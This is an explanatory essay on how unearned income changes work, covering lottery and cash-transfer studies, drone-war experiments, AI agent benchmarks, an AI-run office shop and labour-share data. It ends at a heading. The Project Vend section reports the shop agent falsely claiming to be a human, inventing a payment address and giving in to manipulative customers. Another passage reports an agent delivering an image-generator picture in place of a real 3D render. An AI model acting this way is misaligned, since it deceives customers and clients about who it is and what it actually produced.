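American lottery winners cut their earnings more. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used tax records to compare 90,731 people of working age who had won at least $30,000 between 1999 and 2016 with people who won in later years. Each extra dollar of unearned income a year reduced earnings by 52 cents, almost exactly as the simple rule implies. Winners' income from self-employment fell too, so they were not giving up wages to start businesses.

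The poorest quarter of winners gave up 31 cents of earnings per dollar and the richest quarter 67 cents. Poorer winners were more likely to stop work altogether, but those who quit had smaller wages to lose. An extra $100,000 cut the share of winners in work by about 5 percentage points in the poorest quarter and 2 points in the richest.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the gap between 11 and 52 cents comes from how the researchers measured prizes and earnings. Imbens and colleagues counted prizes before tax and did not ask what the winner's spouse earned. Golosov and colleagues counted prizes after tax and included the earnings of both spouses. In their data, the spouse of a married winner also cut back, by about a third as much as the winner. When Golosov and colleagues used the same measures as earlier American studies, they got similar results.

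Cesarini and colleagues estimate that, over the rest of their lives, Swedes who win the lottery at 20 give up 17 cents of earnings for each dollar won, while those who win at 60 give up 4 cents. These figures also need converting, because they count pay after tax and a 60-year-old Swede usually has about five working years left to cut back.

For a closer comparison, suppose a winner aged 49 spreads the money evenly until 80 and earns 2.5 per cent interest on what is left. Each $100 won then provides about $4.50 a year. Swedish winners earned about $1.10 a year less before tax per $100 won, or 24 cents less for each dollar of yearly income from the prize. That is still less than half the American figure. Golosov and colleagues also found smaller effects in Europe on comparable measures, and they warn against using one country's estimate for another.

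The Massachusetts estimate is hard to reconcile with the simple rule. To get a drop of only 11 cents per dollar, free time would have to count about an eighth as much as consumption. But someone with those tastes and no unearned income would choose to work 71 hours a week. The rule fits both the 11-cent drop and an ordinary 40-hour week only if people treat about 45 hours of the week as open to work and keep the rest for themselves whatever the pay. Imbens and colleagues also set aside a minimum amount of free time in their model. Someone with 45 hours open to work would keep working until unearned income reached about nine times a full-time wage.

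### Trials of regular cash payments

People might receive an income from AI as a monthly payment from a state, which would be less like a jackpot. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied a trial of monthly payments by the research organisation OpenResearch. A thousand people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has often argued that people may need a basic income of some kind if AI takes over their work.

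Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $2,000 a year lower than the comparison group's. Recipients were paid $11,400 a year more than the comparison group, so their other income was lower by about 18 cents for each extra dollar. According to Digital Government Hub's summary of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, recipients also worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week and were about 2 percentage points less likely to have a job or be looking for one. They do not appear to have replaced this work with other productive activities. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

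Many participants had little work to give up. Only 58 per cent had a job, and 32 per cent had a disability, according to Pathways to Work, a US government site that reviews employment research. The effect on people in secure full-time jobs could be quite different.

American cities and states have tried many smaller schemes. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted at least 122 between 2017 and 2025. These paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people, an average of at most about $12,000 each over a whole scheme. In the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

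This average is weak evidence that cash makes people work more. Only four of the 30 trials gave money to at least 500 people. In a trial with 100 people in each group, chance could easily move the difference in employment by 7 percentage points in either direction. A modest payment might help some people find work, for example by covering childcare or a car repair, but this effect would probably not grow in proportion to the payment.

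The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that cash strengthens employment. The organisation, which favours cash programmes, reviewed more than 40 pilots and based this conclusion partly on substantial rises in full-time work in nearly 60 per cent of them. But some of these programmes had no randomly chosen comparison group. People often apply for help when they are out of work, and many of them would have found a job without the cash.

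### An unearned income as large as a full wage

The table applies each estimate to someone who earns $1,000 a week for 40 hours of work and then starts to receive another $1,000 a week without working for it. It assumes that the hourly wage stays at $25 and that every extra dollar has the same effect as the first.

| Source of the estimate | Fall in earnings per dollar | New earnings per week | New hours per week | Unearned income at which work would stop |
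|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 50 cents | $500 | 20 | 2 times the wage |
| Massachusetts lottery | 11 cents | $890 | 36 | 9 times |
| OpenResearch trial | 18 cents | $820 | 33 | 6 times |
| Swedish lotteries, converted | 24 cents | $760 | 30 | 4 times |
| US lotteries, poorest quarter | 31 cents | $690 | 28 | 3 times |
| US lotteries, all winners | 52 cents | $480 | 19 | 2 times |
| US lotteries, richest quarter | 67 cents | $330 | 13 | 1.5 times |

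By any of these estimates, people whose unearned income matched their wage would work less but still do a substantial amount of work on average. The average combines people who quit with people who hardly change their hours. In the American tax records, about half of the drop in winners' wages came from people who stopped working.

The last column is less reliable, because the effect per dollar shrinks as prizes grow. Someone who gives up a $35,000 salary after winning $10 million has cut their earnings by only 35 cents a year for each $100 won, and can't cut them any further. Golosov and colleagues found that earnings fell by more than $5.50 a year per $100 won among people who won less than $300,000, but by less than $1 among people who won over $1 million.

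The average prize in their study was worth about $8,000 a year, less than a quarter of the winners' average earnings. Applying their estimate to a second income as large as a wage therefore means extrapolating far beyond the average prize. The Massachusetts prizes come much closer to that size, and most of those winners kept working. But winners paid tax on their prizes, so someone who won $32,000 a year kept less than that.

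The lottery studies measure earnings and hours, so they can't show how much less a job is worth to someone who keeps it. Under the simple rule, the job has lost three-quarters of its worth to that person by this point.

### What might change if everyone received the money

In the lottery studies and cash trials, a few people received money while nearly everyone around them kept working. Alaska, by contrast, has paid almost all its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built on oil revenue. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had similar employment before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people in work, but a rise of 1.8 percentage points in the share working part-time.

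A small effect would be hard to see in these figures. According to the lottery estimates, a dividend of $1,500 would lower a person's earnings by only about $165 to $780 a year. Jones and Marinescu also suggest that residents spent much of the money locally, which gave shops and other businesses a reason to hire people. This could have offset any wish to work less.

An economy run by AI might not have that second effect. If machines made and delivered what people bought, extra spending would create few jobs for people. Lottery winners also kept the same hourly wage, whereas AI could push wages down or up.

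A person's decision to quit may also depend on whether other people work. A lottery winner who quits has free weekdays while most friends are at work, and may lose some standing by having no job. Quitting could be more attractive if friends quit too. But if jobs became rare, having one might bring more prestige, and some people might keep theirs for that reason.

How long the payments last also affects whether people keep working. The OpenResearch payments stopped after three years, so recipients had good reason to keep jobs that might be hard to get back. People who received an income from AI but did not trust the government or the AI's owners to keep paying it would also have good reason to keep working, partly as insurance.

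### Public support for war without risk to pilots

In experiments about war, researchers have varied the danger to a country's own forces. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, the political scientists Walsh and Schulzke (2018) argue that armed drones reduce the risk to civilians and also to pilots, since an enemy can shoot down a drone without killing its pilot.

They explain that this might lead to more wars because it narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states both want a piece of land worth 100, and each would win a war for it half the time. If fighting costs each of them 20, war is worth 30 to each, so both would prefer any division that gives the first state between 30 and 70. If drones cut the first state's cost to 5, war is worth 45 to it, and it will reject anything less. The range shrinks to between 45 and 70, so a peaceful deal is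 still possible, but the two sides have fewer to choose from.

Walsh and Schulzke expect this effect to be strongest when the enemy can't destroy the drones or otherwise strike back. The militant groups that the United States has attacked with drones since 2002 have mostly been unable to do either. Nuclear weapons may have had the opposite effect, because they made war between states far more dangerous.

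To find out how voters react, Walsh and Schulzke ran survey experiments with the polling company YouGov. They gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different versions of a story and compared their answers. Their book looks at military casualties, harm to civilians, the purpose of an operation and moral hazard, which is the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. They expected drone strikes to be more popular than operations with ground troops, and they call the effects they found "important but nuanced". In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) cites their work among the evidence that Americans are more likely to support sending drones than crewed aircraft or other crewed weapons.

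According to other research that Walsh and Schulzke discuss, public support for the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan fell as American casualties rose, but Americans seem willing to accept casualties when a war secures important interests. If so, removing the danger to soldiers should add the most support to wars with little at stake, which voters would otherwise be most likely to oppose. However, people lose nothing by answering a survey question either way, and a government may ignore public opinion or change it.

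### What officers do after losing a drone

Lin-Greenberg studied a later decision, how a state responds after a rival shoots down one of its aircraft. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents may have differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg designed wargames that varied only whether the aircraft had a crew.

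He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three were told that it was a crewed MC-12 and that the four people on board were lost.

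All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four that had lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, this exact split would have occurred by luck only 1 time in 35. Seven games are too few to measure the size of the effect.

The discussions help explain the result. Players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. The teams that had lost a crew talked about retaliation and the duty to bring home the dead. Two planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, although this risked more deaths and a wider conflict. Even these teams tried to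 choose targets that would limit casualties on the other side.

Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar story to 158 US military officers and asked them to choose a response, from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. Deaths therefore don't explain the whole difference. The officers seem to have treated an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious in itself.

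The teams that had lost a crew never mentioned the cost of the aircraft, so price may not explain the difference, even though a Predator cost about $4 million and an MC-12 about $17 million. When Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump pointed out that nobody had been in it, and the United States answered with a cyberattack. The case also suggests that elected leaders may react as the officers did, although they have to think more about public opinion.

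### More incidents and milder responses

Walsh and Schulzke's argument implies that reducing the risk to soldiers will make war more likely, while Lin-Greenberg argues that drones can keep a crisis from growing into a war. The two claims are compatible, because the first concerns the decision to use force and the second concerns the response to an attack. Lin-Greenberg accepts that states may send drones where they would not send people, so the disagreement is about which effect is larger.

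Suppose flights by crewed aircraft lead to ten shootdowns in a decade, and three of them grow into wider fighting. If drones reduce that risk to one in twenty, it would take 60 shootdowns in a decade to produce three wider conflicts on average. Neither set of experiments shows how many more shootdowns there would be. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expect a mild response, so both sides could add to the number of shootdowns.

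The wargames also leave out the attacks that worry Walsh and Schulzke most. Katunia shot down an unarmed aircraft, and no Katunians died. If an armed drone had killed Katunian soldiers, their government would have had to account for their deaths, and the absence of an American pilot would have done little to calm it. The experiments also can't test Gartzke's fear that states will attack civilians when destroying machines no longer hurts the enemy enough.

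Lin-Greenberg expects a state to show less restraint if it loses so many drones that it can no longer carry out its operations. His players had lost a single Predator, which one of them called "a mostly disposable asset". Losing machines would be much more serious for a state that relied on them for most of its defence, and its leaders might fight to protect them even with no soldiers at risk.

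## Tests of AI agents at paid work and at running a business

The people in these experiments got their money from lotteries, charities and states. In the future Christiano described, the money would come from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as web browsers and spreadsheets. Whether agents can earn that money depends on how good their work is and how much it costs, including the cost of checking it. Since 2025, researchers have given agents real paid work and compared the results with what professionals produced from the same instructions.

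### Office tasks judged by professionals

OpenAI's researchers built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that covers a large part of office work. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US national output. In each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total earnings among those done mainly on a computer. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn $3 trillion a year in total.

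Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task asks for a finished product, such as a report, a slide deck or a design drawing, and often comes with reference files. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

The main results come from 220 of these tasks. Other professionals from the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by a human and an AI system, taking over an hour per comparison. A system's score is the share of comparisons in which the professional judged its work at least as good as the human's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6 per cent. Its documents and slides looked better than those of OpenAI's GPT-5, but GPT-5 followed instructions and calculated more accurately.

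The scores depend partly on taste, since two experts comparing the same work agreed only 71 per cent of the time. The experts could also sometimes guess which work came from a machine, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and the model Grok occasionally included its own name.

Arora (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9 per cent in *GDPVAL* by December 2025. The newest systems are harder to compare with people, because results from September 2026 rank the systems against one another. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an adapted version of the test. On the usual scale for Elo, a rating system from chess, a 45-point gap means that the older model would win about 56 per cent of direct comparisons. Astra may have stopped working too early, since it took 24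 turns per task and Sol took 45.

Astra scored higher than its predecessor on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows from the software company Zapier, but the size of the gain depends on who ran the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rise from 18.1 to 41.4 per cent, while Artificial Analysis's version of the test shows a rise from 60 to 69 per cent.

GDPval also makes the work easier than it would be in an office, because the request contains everything the system needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to less than half their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The test includes no physical work or tasks that depend on talking to colleagues. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness. But they argue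 that even high scores wouldn't show that AI can do a whole digital job, because the tasks are so well defined and self-contained.

### How checking affects the price

At median wages, a professional's work on the average GDPval task costs $361. GPT-5 does the task for about 76 cents, 474 times cheaper. If its work were always as good as a professional's and nobody had to check it, an employer would have no reason to pay a person more than about 11 cents an hour for these tasks. In Restrepo's economic model, the cost of compute limits wages in the same way.

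In reality, somebody has to find out whether the work is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 109 minutes to review it, at a cost of $86. They consider an employer who tries the AI system once, has an expert review the result, and pays the expert to do the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is

cost = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the cost of running the system, *R* is the cost of the review, *H* is the cost of the expert doing the task, and *w* is the chance that the system's work is good enough. For GPT-5, *w* was 39 per cent, so the cost is 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361, or about $307. The bottom three rows of the table apply the same formula to better systems, on the assumption that they cost as much to run as GPT-5.

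| System | Work that is good enough | Expected cost per task | Change from $361 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an older model | 12.5% | $402 | 11% more |
| GPT-5 | 39% | $307 | 15% less |
| One with GPT-5.2's score | 70.9% | $192 | 47% less |
| A perfect one, with review | 100% | $87 | 76% less |
| A perfect one, without review | 100% | $0.76 | over 99% less |

An employer who used GPT-4o in this way would have lost money, even though running it cost only a few cents. As systems improve, the expert's time becomes almost the whole cost. Even with a perfect system, the employer would still pay for nearly two hours of human work on a task that used to take almost seven. The price would fall much further only if employers trusted the system enough to stop checking its work.

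Employers have good reason to keep checking AI work as long as some mistakes are very expensive. When GPT-5's work lost to a human's, other experts judged about 3 per cent of it catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. That is nearly 2 in every 100 tasks overall. An $86 review that caught all of these mistakes would be worth the money if they cost more than about $4,700 each on average. Better systems should make such mistakes less often, so the average mistake would have to cost more to justify the review.

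The calculation somewhat understates the savings from using AI systems. Employers usually have someone check human work too, and experts this experienced earn more than the median wage. An employer can also ask the system to try again after a failure. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 would cut the cost of the work by a factor of 1.63 with unlimited attempts, compared with 1.18 with a single attempt.

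### Complete freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, mostly from people who sell their services on the website Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, architectural drawings, video games and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the files the freelancer received, the finished work, and the fee. The average project took 29 hours and cost $632.60, but half cost $200 or less.

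For each project, three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and whether it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's did. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed with each other 94 per cent of the time, far more often than the experts in GDPval did, probably because most of the agents' work was clearly unacceptable.

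In the first tests, in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, with an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. It would have earned $1,720 of the roughly $144,000 on offer, or 1.2 per cent, so it succeeded mainly with cheaper projects. Across all the agents, nearly half of the deliveries were of poor quality and more than a third were incomplete. Failures included an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes, and a house that changed its appearance from one picture to the next. The agents did well at making sound effects, separating vocals from music, designing logos and writing reports.

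Experts judged GPT-5.2's work at least as good as a professional's in 70.9 per cent of the GDPval comparisons, but it completed only 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects, according to the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Most of the difference probably comes from the type of work. An AI that can write a good report from complete instructions may be unable to build a 3D model in specialised software, notice what is wrong with it and fix it. Freelance projects also leave more for the worker to decide. In December 2025, the two tests therefore gave very different impressions of how close AI was to replacing people who work on computers.

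Agents have improved quickly at these projects too. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported an automation rate of 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, more than six times the original record. Some of this gain came from a better setup. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out. These scores predate the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the best agents today can probably complete more.

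### Whether a client would save money

An agent could spend up to $50 on a project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. A client could let an agent try first and hire a freelancer if it fails. This saves money on average if the agent's chance of success, multiplied by the freelancer's fee, is greater than the cost of the attempt. The table shows how often an agent would have to succeed for this to save money if every attempt used the full budget.

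| Agent | Automation rate | Maximum spending | Rate needed at the average fee of $632.60 | Rate needed at the median fee of $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | 7.9% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | 7.9% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | 23.7% | 75% |

On these figures, trying Opus 4.8 first would save a client about $3 on an average project. Fable 5 completes almost twice as many projects, but trying it first would cost the client about $50 more than hiring the freelancer straight away. So an agent that completes more projects doesn't necessarily give people less reason to do the work.

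The table overstates what the agents cost, because most attempts cost less than the maximum. Clients can also use agents for only some projects. If an agent could make a good logo half the time for $50, a client who would otherwise pay a designer $200 would save $50 on average by trying the agent first and hiring the designer only if it failed. Clients would therefore stop hiring people for some kinds of project long before agents could do most projects.

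It is hard to predict which kinds those will be. In GDPval, AI systems did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours and got steadily worse on longer ones. The Center for AI Safety found no such decline in the freelance projects. Agents still can't transcribe music properly, which a skilled person can do quickly, yet they need only minutes for some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

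The table also leaves out the client's own time, and poor work can be hard to spot. One project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and had no textures. A client would have had to open the model in the right software to notice.

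The Center for AI Safety tried to automate this checking too. Its AI judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators accepted 6.25 per cent. The judge ranked the agents almost correctly, so it can help researchers follow progress, but it isn't reliable enough for a client deciding whether to pay. Judging the work requires the same computer skills that agents lack when doing it, so agents may become good at both around the same time. The savings would then grow very fast, because the client would need neither the freelancer nor the expert who checks the work.

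### Research tasks at OpenAI

AI companies also use agents for their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures by task length.

| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
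|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The results also depend heavily on the type of task. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring the training of a model, but only 25 per cent of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These figures are weaker evidence than the tests with human judges. OpenAI is assessing its own product, and both the success rates and the human hours are estimates. Researchers presumably also choose tasks that they think an agent can manage, so agents may be doing much less than 46 per cent of all research work of this length. But the increase since March is large, and proportionally larger for the longer tasks. METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, also sees fast progress. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,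 2026), adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

The agents are expensive when researchers use them this much. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 a year, assuming 250 working days. The heaviest users used as much as $23,000 worth a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI owns the models, so its costs are probably lower than these prices.

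Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that in September OpenAI estimated its agents produced more than three days of research output for each day a human researcher worked. Together with the median bill, this suggests a price of very roughly $800 for a day of output, which is the daily pay of someone who earns $200,000 a year. The comparison is crude, because the median bill and the company-wide estimate of output may not be comparable, and a day of an agent's output may be less useful than a day of a researcher's.

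OpenAI pays for the agents on top of its researchers' salaries, and Udinmwen quotes the company as saying that people are still central to AI development. If a researcher gets four days' work done in one by directing agents, each hour of their time is worth more to OpenAI. This resembles the temporary premium that people in Restrepo's model earn for doing the last tasks that machines can't do.

### Shops run by AI agents

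Running a business differs from completing a task because no client specifies what the finished work should look like. The agent has to decide what to sell and at what price, and it has to deal with the consequences of its mistakes for weeks. Anthropic tested this in its San Francisco office in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI systems handle long periods of independent work.

A version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for paying. The staff called the agent Claudius. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which told it that it owned the vending machine, had to make a profit by selling popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, chat with customers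 and change prices.

Claudius lost money. Anthropic explains that employees enjoyed talking it into bad deals, especially on tungsten cubes, which it sold at a substantial loss. At one point Claudius also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months*, it made up an address for customers' payments and gave steep discounts to its entire customer base. Most of these failures came from Claudius's tendency to please people who were trying to get something out of it, much more than from not knowing how to run a shop.

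For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools for tracking customers and stock. It also added an agent called Clothius, which made merchandise, and a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash, which set goals and had to approve Claudius's plans. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80 per cent, the agents gave away half as much, and the business became profitable. According to its headline, the agents also debated "eternal transcendence".

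The business was still tiny. AllMind's *Project Vend* mentions takings of $408.75 on one day and, once the shop had three locations, a total of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000. A person who works 40 hours a week for $25 an hour earns $13,000 in a quarter, so even the full target would barely have covered one such wage, before the cost of any stock. Anthropic's employees were also unusual customers, because they knew that the shop was an experiment. The shop also had no high-street rent to pay.

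Andon Labs has since tested models in several other businesses. According to IntuitionLabs, these include a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench and a radio station. A simulation is cheaper than a shop and easier to repeat, but Project Vend suggests that real customers are a harder test, at least when they try to cheat the agent. The Executive Brief describes a café where one agent acts as chief executive and others deal with suppliers, customers and deliveries. It reports that the agents hire staff, manage supplies and get through government labour inspections with no human making the decisions. The article doesn't establish whether the café makes money, and its description comes largely from Andon Labs.

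Agents managed the café while people did the serving, and Andon Labs handled the physical logistics for the office shop. Until robots are good enough, companies run by AI will need people to stack shelves and make coffee under the direction of software, so a chief executive's work may lose its value before a barista's does.

The owners also have some work that they can't hand over. Claudius's instructions called it the owner, but an AI system can't own property, sign a contract or appear in court as a party. If Claudius had failed to pay a supplier, or had sold food that made someone ill, the supplier or customer would have had to make a claim against a company or a person. A passive investor in a large company can leave such problems to its managers, and can't normally lose more than the price of the shares. When those managers are AI agents, somebody still has to be legally responsible,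 and that person has a reason to check the agents' work. As with the experts who review office work, some human time will be worth paying for until people trust the agents or change the law.

### Forecasts of when AI could do every job

None of these tests shows when AI will be able to do all human work, so researchers have asked experts to guess. Forethought cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which AI researchers' median estimate for the full automation of labour was soon after 2100. Trammell and Patel started from that prediction when they argued that inequality could become extreme.

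In the autumn of 2023, Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to assume that scientific progress would continue without major disruption.

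| What machines can do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The two dates for a 50 per cent chance are 69 years apart, although the questions are nearly the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, because some tasks aren't part of anybody's job.

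One possible reason is that the researchers who were asked to forecast full automation first answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon. They may have thought about a surgeon's whole day, while the others thought of the short, clear problems usually used to test AI. The gap between GPT-5.2's scores on office tasks and on freelance projects shows how much the choice of task can matter. People may also find it hard to imagine a world in which nobody needs to work, and so predict that it will come far in the future.

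The exact years in these forecasts deserve little weight, because the date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation moved 48 years closer between two surveys held about a year apart. All these answers also predate AI agents that could complete any noticeable share of freelance projects. The researchers gave a 10 per cent chance of machines being able to do every occupation by 2037, far below Christiano's 2018 estimate of 35 per cent by 2038.

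Grace and her colleagues asked people what machines would be able to do, not whether anyone would use them for it. They also told people to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as when a court wants a human juror. Trammell notes that one might reject the prediction on principle because of goods such as concerts, which people value partly because humans provide them, but the survey's instructions excluded that advantage. The dates forecast only technical ability, so people could go on working for decades afterwards if customers or laws demanded it.

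Work could also stop being worthwhile for most people long before machines can do every job. The last occupation that machines learn to do might employ very few people, and in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, wages collapse before automation is complete.

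## Records of wages, jobs and share ownership

If AI had already made work much less worthwhile, workers would be getting a smaller share of national income, or fewer people would have the jobs that AI can do. There are signs of both in the United States, which keeps unusually detailed records. But workers' share of income began to fall more than twenty years before AI agents could do much paid work, and the clearest job losses are among people in their early twenties.

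### The labour share in the United States

In the third quarter of 2026, American businesses outside farming paid 52.7 per cent of the value of their output to workers in wages and benefits, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share was 65 per cent in the early 1950s, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. It averaged 62.4 per cent in the 1980s and has averaged 55.5 per cent since 2020 (Scheid, 2026).

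The labor share stayed close to 63 per cent for decades before it began to fall in the early 2000s, as economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York explain in Liberty Street Economics' *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026). It has lost about ten percentage points in the 25 years since. At that pace it would take well over a century to reach zero, so nothing like the collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations has happened yet.

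The labour share falls when output per hour grows faster than hourly pay after inflation. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour grew by 2.4 per cent and real hourly pay by 0.7 per cent, a difference that lowers the share by a little under one percentage point. Workers were slightly better off than a year earlier but received a smaller share of the economy's income. Restrepo's model predicts the same pattern on a much larger scale.

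In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein (writing as econjared) quotes a calculation that real hourly wages have risen by 3 per cent since the end of 2019 and profits by 50 per cent. Someone who earned $25 an hour and received $100 a week from shares in 2019 would now have $25.75 an hour and $150 a week if both had grown by those percentages. Under the simple rule for choosing between work and free time, their best working week would shrink only from 38 hours to about 37, because they own few shares.

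It isn't clear how much of the recent fall is due to AI. The New York Fed economists found that the labour share fell within the fourteen sectors they studied, not because activity had moved from sectors that pay out a lot in wages, like healthcare, to sectors like manufacturing. They also found that its path since the pandemic resembles earlier recoveries. But a fall within sectors doesn't rule out AI, because a bank that replaces clerks with software lowers the labour share within its own sector.

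### Problems with measuring the labour share

DiSalvo and York argue that owners receive much less than the 47 per cent that the Bureau's figure seems to leave for them. Their article for the think tank Tax Foundation, *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, divides up each dollar of the whole country's gross income in the second quarter of 2026.

| Where the dollar went | Cents |
|---|---|
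| Workers' pay and benefits | 50.4 |
| Profits after corporate tax, interest and rent | nearly 17 |
| Income of people who run their own businesses or partnerships | 6.7 |
| Replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software | nearly 17 |
| Taxes on production, imports and company profits | 9.8 |

Workers' share of US income fell to 49.6% in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

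Workers get 68.3 per cent of the income that reaches people, which excludes the money spent replacing old equipment and the tax that goes to the government. That is about the same as in the late 1940s but below the roughly 75 per cent of the 1970s. The share that clearly belongs to owners has grown from 17 per cent in 2000 to 22.6 per cent. The biggest jump came in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

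DiSalvo and York slightly overstate labour's share because they subtract corporate tax from profits but leave payroll taxes in workers' pay. Adding the corporate tax back would lower labour's share from 68 to about 66 per cent, although it would also lower the older figures. Even by their figures, the owners' share has grown by a third since 2000.

The net figure is more useful for understanding whether people will work, because they care about the money that reaches workers and owners. The gross figure is a better guide to how much of production depends on machines. The gap between the two could become much larger if companies spend heavily on AI chips, which lose their value quickly.

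The income of people who work for themselves is harder to classify. The Bureau assumes they pay themselves the average hourly rate for employees and counts the rest as income from capital. If employees average $45 an hour and a plumber with her own business makes $60, the Bureau treats $15 as income from capital, even if she owns little more than a van. DiSalvo and York estimate that this method assigned less than a fifth of self-employment income to capital in 1990 and assigns about half now.

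Tax rules have also led owners to relabel their pay. A doctor who owns a practice can often save tax by taking money out as profit instead of salary, while doing the same work. Bernstein cites research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that attributes about a third of the decline to this relabeling. He thinks the rest is real and reflects workers' weaker bargaining power.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

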